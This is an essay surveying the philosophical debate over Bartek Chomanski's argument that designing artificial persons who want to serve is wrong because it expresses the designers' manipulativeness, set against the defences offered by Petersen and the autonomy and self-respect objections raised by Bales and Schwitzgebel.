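# Bartek Chomanski's critique of designing artificial people to serve

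## Why would anyone defend building artificial people who want to serve?

Bartek Chomanski is a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology. In "What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?" (*Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, 2019), he argues that it is wrong to build artificial persons who want to serve us. An artificial person is a created being, robotic or biological, with the moral status of a typical human being. A willing servant is an artificial person designed so that its strongest desire is to serve human beings. Chomanski grants that such servants could benefit society and could be autonomous, but he argues that the wrong lies in their designers' manipulative attitude. His title is a response to Steve Petersen's "Designing People to Serve" (2011), one of three papers in which Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, defends the practice.

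Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally, to some extent, for its own sake. Humans have moral status, and so do many animals. Participants in the debate stipulate that artificial persons have as much of it as we do, which excludes ordinary appliances. They use "person" in a philosophical sense that goes back to John Locke and does not depend on species. In Petersen's example, the film alien E.T. is a person but not a human. Artificial persons might be possible even if robots could never think, because a laboratory might one day assemble human-like DNA from scratch and produce a person of flesh and blood.

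### Walker's happy slave

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen found only one earlier philosophical discussion devoted to the subject, an online piece Mark Walker had published the year before. Walker imagines the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your two children, Jack and Jill. Once activated, it hurries to your house and begs you for the job. Nobody threatens it, and the work makes it happy.

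Walker thinks the nanny is still a slave to the desire its makers gave it. He points out that happiness is not conclusive evidence of freedom. He says the makers have robbed the nanny of "the ability to decide and execute a life plan" of its own, which he calls paternalism. His objection is about autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own desires and reasons (theories differ a good deal on what that requires), so the nanny's happiness doesn't answer it. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), a chapter on sex robots published in a 2017 collection, Petersen quotes a similar argument from an 1848 article in Frederick Douglass's newspaper *The North Star*. The article argued that if slaves really were contented, that alone would condemn slavery forever, because of what it must have done to them.

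### Service without force

Petersen concedes that enslaving a person is wrong whatever the person is made of, and he is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person. But he understands slavery as forcing someone to work against their will, and a willing servant has no contrary will to overcome. He sees no problem with robots who happen to choose service out of many possible careers, and he thinks it is plainly wrong to alter an existing person so that they come to want servitude. He defends the intermediate case of creating a person who wants to serve from the first moment they exist.

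Such a servant could leave if it changed its mind. Customers would pay for its creation, roughly as parents pay an obstetrician, but would not own it. In the later chapter, Petersen adds that the servant might owe the cost of its own manufacture, plus a reasonable profit for the manufacturer. This makes its freedom to leave less obvious, since it would begin life in debt to the people who chose its desires. Petersen acknowledges that indentured servitude can shade into ownership and asks for protections such as bankruptcy.

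Petersen's positive case starts from the claim that what a being desires is contingent. Retrievers love to fetch because breeders made them that way, and most of us see nothing wrong with playing fetch with them. If a retriever were far more intelligent but had the same tastes, Petersen thinks, fetching would not obviously become an indignity. He draws on a view from the philosophy of mind that intelligence is something like adaptability in pursuing goals, whatever those goals are. Evolution gave humans a taste for food and sex, and a designer could give a robot an equally keen taste for the look and smell of clean laundry, which would be no more arbitrary than our taste for tea.

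In a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the argument for building artificial people who want to serve. It starts from the premise that, other things being equal, it is not wrong for a person to satisfy its deepest desires. We could create an artificial person whose deepest desire was to serve us and give it the opportunity to do so. The argument concludes that creating it is not wrong, other things being equal. This relies on a widely held view that satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, as long as the object of the desire is not immoral. Danaher found the case "somewhat appealing" but declined to endorse it.

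The argument has a gap, because its first premise is about a person who already has certain desires, while its conclusion is about giving a person those desires. One can let a robot that loves laundry do the laundry and still hold that nobody should have made the robot.

### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make almost any kind of person out of metal or biomolecules, and he asks which of its buttons we may press. The first makes an ordinary human baby from the genetic information of two willing parents, which looks no worse than existing fertility treatments. The next makes a similar person out of metal, and he finds no reason why the material should matter. Then come "enhanced" people, who are immune to the appeal of tobacco or take unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents work hard to instil such tastes, and we generally praise them for it. Finally,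 suppose we order someone with a very strong inclination to help cure cancer. She is already close to being a designed servant, and it is hard to say how we have wronged her.

Servants are a small step from here. A general servant takes its greatest pleasure in making other people happy and looks for chances to help. A specific servant wants to do a particular job, such as minding your children or doing laundry. Petersen expects the buttons for specific servants to be the most controversial, because they recall the Deltas of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a caste bred for menial labour.

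Petersen uses the same thought experiment for the enhanced person and the general servant. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce human beings who like nothing better than helping others. Giving birth to one would not be wrong, and we would not think the child unfree. But the Person-o-Matic could make a molecular duplicate of that child today. If the evolved person is autonomous and the duplicate is not, then autonomy depends on how a being came to exist, even when the result is exactly the same. Petersen finds this hard to believe. Bales assumes that the origin of a person's desires can bear on autonomy, and the duplicate example is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares that assumption. For the specific servant, Petersen adds that the content of a desire makes no difference to freedom, so a sculptor, a nanny and a launderer with equally strong inborn desires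 are equally free.

Petersen imagines a desire to serve about as strong as human hunger, which is less than compulsion. Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, and a servant could likewise reflect on its desire and resist it. Following Harry Frankfurt, Petersen thinks the capacity to reconsider one's desires is part of what makes something a person. He holds that if a servant did reason its way out of doing laundry, it would be wrong to force it back to work. He does not expect this to happen often, because the designers will have made it roughly as unlikely as humans giving up food and sex. He thinks we would also have obligations to servants, so if nudity came into fashion and the washing ran out, we would owe the launderer a supply of unnecessarily dirty clothes.

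The comparison with hunger somewhat understates the problem. Hunger takes up part of the day and leaves room for other projects, whereas a desire to serve that outranks everything else could fill a life. Petersen's partial answer in the 2016 chapter is that designers could make the desire subside for a set time after each satisfaction, so that the robot could pursue its other interests. This would give the robot more of a life of its own, but also make it less of a servant.

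He then returns to Walker's life plan. He argues that the servant should be free to do exactly what it wants, within the limits we set for adult humans. If that much freedom is enough for human autonomy, it should be enough for the robot's. He thinks Immanuel Kant's rule against using people as mere means does not change this conclusion, because the rule forbids using people without regard for their own ends. An author and a reader, for example, use each other without either being wronged. Likewise, the servant pursues an end of its own when it washes our clothes.

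### A lesser life, but whose loss?

Petersen suspects that objections about autonomy may hide another worry, that an artificial person capable of philosophy will spend its days on laundry and never use that ability. John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and the launderer seems to resemble the satisfied fool. Petersen doubts this. Mill judges which pleasures are higher by what people prefer once they have tried both, and a launderer who had experienced Shakespeare might sincerely prefer laundry. It might also enjoy both, and listen to Mahler when it tired of washing. On stricter theories, some goods, especially intellectual ones, belong to any person's good life whether or not that person wants them. Petersen replies that service can occupy the whole mind. His imagined sex robots write poetry and conduct serious research in pursuit of their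 calling. This reply works better for a nanny than for a launderer, because it is hard to find an intellectual vocation in laundry.

Petersen also argues that even if the launderer's life is worse than a sculptor's, we wrong no one by pressing the laundry button. The launderer did not exist before it had its desires, and pressing the sculptor button would have made somebody else. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. It is hard to say that an act harms someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. One might object that the same robot body could have received either program. Petersen replies that if the body is the person, then dismantling it before anyone programs it would also harm that person, which he takes to be absurd.

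He allows that an act can be wrong without harming anyone in particular, because it produces less well-being than an alternative. If we could make only a sculptor or a launderer, perhaps we should make the sculptor. But we could make both. And under a rule against adding any life that falls short of the best, most human parents would have to stop having children.

Walker anticipated the defense that artificial servants would have lives worth living, and called it "somewhat desperate". He wrote that someone who must choose between one punch in the face and two will choose one, but should first check whether they could avoid being punched at all. Petersen thinks the comparison is unfair. He argues that if the servant's life is worth living, the choice is between one kiss and two, and it would be foolish to refuse one kiss because someone else might have had two.

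Petersen recognizes that, by this reasoning, the miller's daughter in the fairy tale does no wrong in promising her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin, because without the promise she would never have married the king and the child would never have been born. He calls this result counterintuitive. In the 2007 paper he also concedes that the permission to add modestly good lives is the most controversial step toward what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller flourishing one. The non-identity problem challenges the claim that we harm the servant by giving it a worse life, but it doesn't answer Walker's objection that we have taken over a decision that belonged to the servant, since a person can be glad to exist and still have that complaint.

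Petersen is not wholly convinced himself. In 2011 he admitted that he sometimes could not shake the feeling of "something ethically fishy", and could not tell whether it was the beginning of a better objection or like the fear people feel on a transparent bridge they know is safe. He gives the feeling little weight because gut reactions to beings unlike ourselves have a poor record. Bales counters that instinctive sympathy has also helped drive many desirable moral revolutions. Petersen still thinks policy should err on the safe side if the controversy persists, because decent intellects once thought they had good reasons for human slavery.

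### Designed by someone in particular

Maciej Musiał renewed the autonomy objection in 2017, drawing on Jürgen Habermas's critique of eugenics. Danaher set out the argument and responded to it in *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Petersen had compared designing people to raising children, since parents also try to shape them. Musiał replies that a child can challenge its parents' expectations, whereas a designed person has its makers' expectations built in and can trace them to somebody's intention. It is also permanently unequal to its designer. Danaher doubts that natural origins make anyone more the author of their own life, because evolution and culture are outside forces too, and the desires they produce are only harder to trace. Yet he concedes that the worry has some force when the designer has a very specific purpose, such as getting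 the ironing done, and willing servants would be designed for such a purpose. He adds that a society able to design people could probably reprogram them too, so a servant could give up its purpose. But this helps only servants who want to give it up, and their designers will have made sure that few do.

Despite their disagreements, Walker, Petersen, Musiał and Danaher mostly ask whether the design wrongs the servant, by enslaving it, stunting it or making it less than an equal. If they find no such wrong, they have little left to object to. Petersen also considers whether having servants might make us callous towards people who do not want to do our dirty work, and answers that we can generally tell what different people value. In 2007 he gave a few lines to the idea that designing such a creature is simply not virtuous, but he thought this sounded ad hoc because it leaves us wondering why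 the designing is vicious. Chomanski offers an answer by naming the vice.

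## What does Chomanski grant to the defenders, and does he grant too much?

Chomanski sets two conditions on the artificial servants he discusses. The human-level condition requires human-level intelligence, autonomy, rationality, a moral character and a conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living). The servitude condition requires designers to make the being reliably willing to serve the relevant human needs above almost everything else. Walker claims that a robot nanny is a slave to the desire its makers gave it. If that were right, the being would not be autonomous, and nothing could meet both conditions. Chomanski therefore has to explain how an autonomous being could also be a dependable servant.

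Part of his explanation is that the desire to serve has limits. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) describes the desire, much as Petersen does, as extremely strong but possible to overcome. The servant meets only morally unobjectionable needs, and by unobjectionable means. In 2019 he also thought it plausible that any such being would have some basic drives of its own, whatever its programmers put in. Some of his critics instead describe a servant that wants only to serve.

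### The comparison with immigration

Chomanski grants that a society could be better off with willing servants, and supports this by comparing their arrival to immigration. Both add workers who may accept lower pay than existing workers, and both raise the fear that newcomers will take jobs or push down wages. Many economists think immigration benefits the receiving country on balance, and if they are right, servants might bring similar benefits. Chomanski's argument doesn't depend on their being right, because he only wants to sketch a possible scenario in which servants do more good than harm.

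Necessary but dangerous jobs often pay more than safe jobs that need similar skill, because employers have to overcome people's reluctance to do them. A willing servant has no such reluctance, so Chomanski expects it to earn less in this scenario than a human in the same position. He adds that nobody would build servants commercially unless they were a better investment than human workers. His servants are still paid, whereas Petersen asked in 2007 whether we could use artificial people as unpaid labour. A state might also bar servants from political participation and public assistance. Chomanski replies that this need not be especially unfair to them, since many countries deny immigrants the same rights.

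The comparison with immigrants supports the claim about total benefits better than the claim about fairness. Immigrants usually move because they expect a better life, and most remain citizens of some country. A servant has no earlier life to improve on and no other state to turn to. The treatment of immigrants also doesn't show that the exclusion is fair, because it may be unfair to both groups. The missing wage premium raises a similar problem, since a servant that doesn't mind the risk of dying in a mine still faces it.

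These objections do not refute Chomanski's concession, because an arrangement can be unfair and still produce more benefit than harm. But they do show that some of the benefit comes from designing servants to accept terms that humans would refuse, which helps make them cheap.

### Autonomy and the power to reconsider

Chomanski also grants that willing servants could be autonomous if their makers give them the ability to reflect on their motives and possibly change them. On this view, which is close to Petersen's, autonomy depends on how a person's mind works now. It is hard to say how strong a desire can become before it threatens autonomy. Chomanski mentions addiction as a difficult case but does not try to settle it.

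Chomanski concedes only that servants could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. He admits that they might not be autonomous on the theory of the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks autonomy depends on a person's history as well as their present psychology. He also notes an argument by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä that Mele's view would make it impossible for any AI to be autonomous. He then sets history aside and concentrates on threats to autonomy in the servant's present psychology.

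Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks Chomanski sets these theories aside too quickly. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and partly on their relations with other people. He supports the assumption about history with an example from Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but is thriving in her own way, until the dean of her department hypnotises her and turns her into Ann's psychological twin, with the same values and the same ability to reflect on them. Yet it is natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has severely impaired Beth's autonomy. If that is right, a test based only on how someone's mind works now will miss the difference.

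Bales draws on Joseph Raz for the claim about relations. Raz described autonomy as partly a social ideal, and thought that coercion and manipulation violate a person's independence because they subject one person's will to another's. On this view, part of Beth's trouble is that the dean has put his will in place of hers.

One obvious difference between Beth and a willing servant is that Beth had values before the dean replaced them. Chomanski similarly argues in 2023 that a servant has no capacities or values before its designers program it, so they cannot override any that it developed independently of them. Bales answers with a test that does not require an earlier self. He reads Mele as holding that makers compel a desire when they implant it so deeply that the creature is practically unable to shed it. The servants in Bales's paper want nothing unrelated to their service, so they have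 no contrary desire that could start them on a different course. By this test, their makers have compelled them to want servitude.

Humans arguably have desires of this kind too, such as those for food and warmth. Bales thinks we remain autonomous because these desires are only one part of a rich mental life, which also includes desires we can shed and desires we acquired for ourselves. By the same reasoning, a desire to serve as strong as hunger is harmless only in a servant with plenty of other desires.

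Chomanski's servants want to serve above almost everything else, but they want other things too. Bales accepts that, on Mele's theory, we could make a being serve us to some extent without impairing its autonomy. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of servant we have in mind. Chomanski's concession is plausible for a servant that resembles a person with a strong vocation, but much less plausible for one whose whole mind is devoted to service.

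Bales prefers another account. He suggests that an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for their agency, regardless of how many other desires they have. Physical laws cannot disrespect anyone, so they do not threaten human autonomy. Bales objects to makers who direct another being's agency toward their own wishes and so treat it as a tool. He does not object to design as such, and he doubts that his own autonomy would be impaired if a god had designed him.

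This brings Bales close to Chomanski, who also finds fault with the makers' attitude. But Bales thinks the makers' disrespect makes the servant less autonomous, whereas Chomanski's objection is meant to hold even if the servant's autonomy is intact. A drawback of Bales's account is that two servants with identical minds could differ in autonomy solely because their makers had different attitudes. But anyone who agrees with Mele about Ann and Beth has already accepted that identical minds can differ in autonomy, though not necessarily for this reason.

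### Is the servant obsessive or servile?

In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. Many people think she lacks autonomy, although nobody forces her to live this way. If she lacks it because she is so deferential, then willing servants probably lack it too, however well they can reflect.

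Chomanski avoids this conclusion by arguing that the wife's problem is obsessiveness. Bales accepts that obsessiveness may sometimes impair autonomy, but he does not think it is the main issue in her case. He says he would judge a father who was extremely servile towards his children much the same way. He allows that the wife may have internalised her own oppression, as a designed servant probably would not have, and that this may make her case worse. But he thinks servility meaningfully impairs autonomy by itself.

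We can test the two diagnoses by separating the traits. Suppose a woman is calm and has plenty of free time, but on every question she finds out what her husband wants and then wants that. She isn't obsessive, yet she doesn't seem to govern her own life. A composer who thinks about nothing but string quartets is obsessive, but the quartets are the composer's own project. These cases support Bales. They also suggest that Chomanski grants too much when he treats the capacity for reflection as sufficient, since the wife may have that capacity but never use it to form a view of her own.

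Bales thinks the problem is that the servant's desires are derivative. A general servant, in Petersen's sense, wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Because all its aims depend on somebody else's, Bales thinks it hardly governs itself. He recognises that this explanation applies less well to a servant that simply loves doing laundry, since its desire is useful to us but doesn't depend on what we want. To show that the launderer's autonomy is impaired, he has to rely on how and why its makers gave it that desire.

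### The missing self-respect

A different objection is that willing servants would not value themselves enough. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, illustrate it with a talking cow adapted from a Douglas Adams novel. The cow introduces itself to restaurant customers as the dish of the day and is offended when one orders a salad. Although the cow has a mind like theirs and consents to being eaten, Schwitzgebel and Garza think something is still wrong, because it treats its life as less important than a meal. They blame the cow's creators and propose that any AI with human-like moral status should appropriately appreciate its own value.

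Schwitzgebel and Garza's Robo-Jeeves is closer to an ordinary servant. He brings your morning tea and filters your email, but he would burn off his legs to make you smile, and he agrees with all your political opinions. Petersen could reply that he defends service, not self-destruction. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that human servants have tended to die early. If Robo-Jeeves takes nothing for himself, his employer, Bertie Wooster, will probably get the medical care and the life vest in an emergency.

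They also think Robo-Jeeves depends on Wooster in a way that is incompatible with thinking for himself. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves has to share the inconsistency. If Wooster dies, Robo-Jeeves must suddenly reorganise everything he cares about, whereas Wooster would not have to if he lost his butler. Some dependence is normal, since a parent may want a child to have whichever ice cream the child prefers, but Robo-Jeeves has no desires that are independent in the way most of the parent's are.

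Schwitzgebel and Garza find the case of Sun Probe harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off on a three-day mission into the Sun. Its makers have given it values that put the mission first, and it will feel intense pleasure as it sends back its final discoveries and dissolves. It doesn't subordinate itself to any particular person, and a human scientist might also think such a mission worth dying for, so it is hard to say that Sun Probe lacks self-respect, just as it is with Petersen's launderer.

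They suggest that Sun Probe's desires have the wrong history. They compare Sun Probe with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, encounters other ways of living and eventually chooses to become a solar scientist. By the time Second Probe flies into the Sun, it may be identical to Sun Probe except for its memories. They think Second Probe chose more autonomously, although they do not claim that Sun Probe has no autonomy. They conclude that a being with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should have time to explore other values and possibly change its own.

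In one of his two replies from 2023, Chomanski imagines someone instilling a set of values in a person at one percent a month, then doing it faster and faster. No small increase in speed seems to make a moral difference, so he doubts that instilling the values instantly is any worse than doing it slowly. This does not quite answer the objection, because Second Probe's childhood matters for the alternatives it offers, not for how long it lasts. A slow upbringing that hid every alternative would have the same fault as instant programming.

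He also says that Robo-Jeeves or Sun Probe could reflect on its initial values during its life and endorse them or not. This is a better reply, but it helps little in Sun Probe's case, since Sun Probe has only three days and has already begun its fatal journey. Robo-Jeeves could have decades, but his makers designed him to defer to Wooster even in his opinions, so he may have little basis for judging those values independently.

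Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, considers only what kind of person the servant has become, regardless of its history. His main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who devotes herself to a girl named Josie and would gladly die to make Josie's life even modestly better. At the end of the novel, Klara stands in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be an atrocity to make someone like Klara, even though she is happy, because she cannot value herself as Josie's equal.

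Chomanski argues that self-respect is good in itself. If a being that did not recognise its own worth came to recognise it, and nothing else changed, he thinks the world would be better. He admits that this will persuade only people who share the intuition. He also argues that it would be strange to owe respect to every person except oneself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realised that one of them was you, it would be odd to conclude that this passenger alone did not deserve your respect. Kantian and Aristotelian ethics and the major monotheistic religions also value self-respect. He expects classical utilitarians to disagree with him, because a world full of delighted servants would contain a great deal of pleasure.

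Schwitzgebel thinks humble work is compatible with self-respect. He describes a man at his university who has cleaned up the student cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s. The man enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. The job suits his interests. A robot that chose a similar life would also have self-respect if it would quit when conditions became bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. But such a robot might not be reliable enough to meet Chomanski's servitude condition.

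Chomanski doubts that willing servants must debase themselves. He thinks they might be overzealous, but they could also be kind, honest and courageous. He treats extreme servility like that of Robo-Jeeves as a special case. A servant could also sincerely believe that it is our equal and still prefer to serve us. Bales, who shares the worry about self-respect, replies that this belief is not enough, because the servant must also live in a way that responds appropriately to its own value.

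### What Chomanski gains by conceding so much

Chomanski's conclusion does not depend on the outcome of these disputes, because he objects to the designers' manipulative attitude and already supposes that the servant is neither harmed nor unfree. If Bales or Schwitzgebel is right, we have another reason not to build willing servants.

Their arguments are easier to challenge. Bales says his conclusion holds if autonomy depends on history and relationships and also limits what an autonomous person can want. He also worries, though he doubts it, that he may be treating something peculiar to humans as if it mattered for every sophisticated mind. A defender of creating artificial servants can reject any of these assumptions.

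Bales also answers Petersen's appeal to the non-identity problem, replying that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. He thinks they act wrongly even if the child would rather exist as a slave than not exist. Following Doran Smolkin, he suggests that we can wrong people by creating them without a central good of a flourishing life, such as autonomy.

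Chomanski doesn't need a theory of this kind, because he can grant that the servant has a good life and no cause for complaint. But then he can't appeal to any injury to the servant to explain what is wrong with making it. He has to locate the fault in the designers' attitude and show that this attitude is objectionable even when it leaves nobody worse off.

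## Why would the designers be manipulative if nobody is harmed?

Chomanski calls the vice manipulativeness and takes his account of it from the philosopher Marcia Baron, whose *Manipulativeness* (2003) is about the character trait rather than the act of manipulation. Baron uses Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Everyone has to influence other people sometimes, and a person with the relevant virtue influences the right people to the right degree, at the right time, by the right means and for the right ends. The manipulative person is too ready to "orchestrate things so as to lead others to act as he wants". At the other extreme are people who influence others too little, such as those who keep helpful advice to themselves or let a drunk guest drive home.

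Chomanski can ask whether the designers have a vice without first finding someone they have hurt. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that even if a "nudge", such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, benefits people, that does not settle whether it is wrongly manipulative. The philosopher Sarah Buss has argued that our duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy, since people still make their own choices when others manipulate them.

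### From the desire to the vice

Laid out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. People who build a willing servant try to make it almost impossible, psychologically, for the servant to choose any life except service.
2. They thereby reduce its realistic choice of career to about one, and they ignore its own ability to respond to reasons.
3. Limiting another person's options and disregarding their reasoning in this way expresses manipulativeness.
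4. An act that expresses manipulativeness is wrong.
5. So it is wrong to build a willing servant.

Chomanski thinks this may hold even if the servant can reflect on its desires. Designers who give it that capacity don't entirely ignore reflection, but they also arrange for it to almost always lead to the answer they want.

Chomanski also thinks this attitude is unavoidable for designers, because anyone who agrees to build a servant "cannot help but suppose" that its plan of life is up to the programmers. A designer may be kind and hope the servant enjoys itself, but customers want a reliable servant, and the designer can supply one only by deciding in advance what it will want to do.

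### Nobody in the audience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Chomanski does not choose among them but relies on an example that few people would dispute, extremely effective subliminal messaging. He admits that such messaging belongs more to thought experiments than to real life. A viewer who drinks a Coke because of a hidden message has not considered any reason for drinking it. Similarly, the servant starts life wanting to devote itself to laundry, though nobody has given it a reason to.

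Unlike the viewer, who had tastes and plans before the message appeared, the servant had none until its designers created them, so it is hard to say whom the designers have manipulated. Chomanski answers that they can be manipulative without manipulating anyone. Musiał finds this somewhat counterintuitive but accepts it.

A hypothetical case makes it easier to see how someone could be manipulative without harming anyone. An advertiser splices a hidden command into a film, but a snowstorm keeps everyone away from the only screening. He has manipulated nobody, but he plainly thinks he is entitled to arrange strangers' choices. Robert Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, makes a similar point about murder. We judge a bungled attempt nearly as harshly as a successful one, because failing through incompetence does little to improve our opinion of the motive.

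But the advertiser failed, whereas the servant's designers get exactly what they wanted. To separate the designers' attitude from the result, suppose two laboratories each produce a launderer. In the first, the engineers intend to make a person with ordinary, varied tastes, but a power cut corrupts the file and the person wakes with an overwhelming love of laundry. In the second, the engineers write the same file on purpose because a hotel chain has ordered it. The two launderers have identical minds and are equally happy. The first engineers may have been careless, but Chomanski's argument condemns only the second, because they decided what somebody else would do with their life. If the first laboratory notices how useful its mistake is and starts selling copies, it becomes manipulative too, although the copies are no different from the original.

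Petersen's argument about the molecular duplicate doesn't answer Chomanski's objection. Chomanski can agree that the evolved helper and its exact copy are equally autonomous, because his objection is to the attitude of whoever presses the button on the Person-o-Matic. The evolved helper was produced by natural selection, which has no attitude towards anybody.

The two launderers also show a limit of the argument. Anyone who shares Schwitzgebel's dismay at Klara will find the accidental launderer regrettable too, but manipulativeness cannot explain why, because nobody was manipulative in that case.

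### Mars and the robot dog

Chomanski compares his argument with one that Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made in 1999 against terraforming, or giving another planet an environment like Earth's. Sparrow summarizes the argument in Nautilus' *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (2017). He thinks terraforming Mars would display two vices even if the planet is lifeless and there is nobody there to harm. One is insensitivity to beauty, because the project would destroy a landscape that includes the tallest known volcano on any planet. The other is hubris. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* quotes the 1999 article, in which he called the idea "arrogant vandalism".

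Chomanski observes that Sparrow's conclusion is interesting partly because most people see nothing wrong with exploring space. By contrast, an argument against designing servants may seem only to confirm people's first reaction. Chomanski partly accepts this, but says that many of his students firmly support building such servants when they first hear of the idea.

Sparrow's work on robots is a closer parallel. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which a man kicks a robot dog, Spot, to show how well it keeps its balance. Many viewers called this cruel, although Spot feels nothing. Sparrow adds imaginary cases, including a man who speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at and beats his black one. He argues that such behaviour shows real vice even if it never affects how the man treats people, and that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, whether or not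 it can suffer.

Sparrow's robots have no moral status, whereas a willing servant has as much as we do. This makes Chomanski's case easier to argue, because the servant's designers take the wrong attitude towards a real person. But they may want the servant to have a happy life, so their fault is harder to recognise than that of someone who enjoys the appearance of pain.

Sparrow thinks vice and virtue differ here, since kindness to a robot is not virtuous. Virtue requires practical wisdom, and a wise person would know that the robot gains nothing. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for it in people's judgements by asking 146 adults in the United States to rate characters in short stories about robots. The characters' behaviour ranged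 from highly objectionable to admirable. Participants rated characters who behaved better as more virtuous, and the curve that best fitted the ratings was symmetrical, so the experiment did not confirm Sparrow's hypothesis. However, the shape of the curve is uncertain because answers to the questions about whether the behaviour was permissible were inconsistent with one another, scoring 0.288 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency.

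Chomanski needs only the part of Sparrow's view that concerns vice, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues gives no reason to doubt that part. They found that people do judge a person's character by how that person treats a robot, but whether they are right to do so is a philosophical question.

### How much steering is too much?

Baron's account depends on excess, but neither she nor Chomanski says exactly where excess begins. Chomanski considers a servant that would choose service in only 80 cases out of 100, and then asks about 60 and 51. Building the 80 percent servant still seems manipulative to him, but he admits that any precise threshold may be arbitrary.

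An arbitrary threshold causes little trouble in clear cases. There is no exact number of phone calls at which a salesman becomes a pest, but forty in a day is too many. The doubtful cases also matter less than they seem, because a being with a 51 percent chance of choosing service would hardly satisfy Chomanski's requirement that a servant be reliably willing.

The percentages may be the wrong measure. Suppose a person could take up any of a hundred careers and, without special design, would be equally likely to choose each. Raising the chance of choosing service to 51 percent would then be a huge increase from 1 percent, but if there were only two careers, it would be a tiny increase from 50 percent. The important considerations seem to be how much the designers changed the odds and whose purposes the change serves.

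Chomanski also discusses servants that live forever. If every possibility comes about in an infinite future, each servant will eventually choose to stop serving, so its designers have not completely closed off other lives. He still thinks building such servants is manipulative, and a simple calculation supports him. If a servant has a constant one in a thousand chance of quitting each year, the probability that it is still serving after *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, which approaches zero but takes about 693 years to fall to a half. Designers who arrange several centuries of probable service have steered the servant a great deal, even if it is almost certain to leave eventually.

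The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection to Baron's account, which is that people can try to influence others too much without being manipulative. Its examples are coercion and a person who keeps offering rational arguments to somebody who has every right to decide alone and has asked them to stop. Chomanski's argument can handle both examples because it relies on more than excess. The designers both narrow the servant's options and bypass the servant's reasoning. The persistent arguer does neither, and a robber with a gun removes options but still gives his victim a reason to hand over the money.

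The designers also go much further than people who flatter a friend or make a relative feel guilty. Such people usually want to influence a particular decision, whereas the designers settle what somebody will care about most, and it is hard to think of a matter that belongs more clearly to the person concerned.

### Following orders and forming habits

A programmer might say that the company made the decision. Chomanski allows that some programmers may not be manipulative, but he says they would still be taking part in a manipulative enterprise. This is sensible, but it changes the argument slightly. If an employee writes the code without sharing the attitude behind it, we can't explain what is wrong with the act by saying that it expresses the employee's vice. We need a further principle about helping other people act on their vices.

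Designers could be manipulative without ever thinking of themselves as steering anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about the means. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim. An engineer who thinks only about meeting the customer's specification could easily fit this description.

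Chomanski adds that building servants may damage the designers' characters. Someone who gets used to arranging artificial people's lives may begin to treat humans and animals the same way. Musiał agrees, and thinks the danger is greater than with violent games or pornography because the servants are actual persons. Nobody can test this yet, and Sparrow warns that researchers have argued for decades about whether fantasy affects behaviour. He advises critics of cruelty to robots to find an argument that doesn't depend on the answer. Chomanski's main objection meets that standard, since it would hold even if designing servants had no effect on how the designers treated anyone else.

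### Does a bad attitude make the act wrong?

We often criticise people's motives without criticising what they did. A businessman might pay for a new hospital wing only to humiliate a rival who cannot afford to. He is spiteful, but paying for the wing was not wrong. A defender of willing servants could similarly say that their designers may be too fond of control, but that making the servants may still not be wrong.

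Chomanski's best answer is that the designers cannot avoid the manipulative attitude. A generous person could have paid for the same hospital wing, so we can separate the gift from the spite. But if nobody can build a willing servant without presuming to decide its life, nobody could build one from a better motive. In virtue ethics, as Sparrow describes it, we ask what a person with the appropriate virtues would do in the same situation. On Chomanski's view, that person would not build the servant. This also deals with an awkward point in Sparrow's Nautilus essay, that a single cruel act does not make a kind person cruel. A designer might build one servant and never try to control anybody again, but a person who was not manipulative would still refuse to build it.

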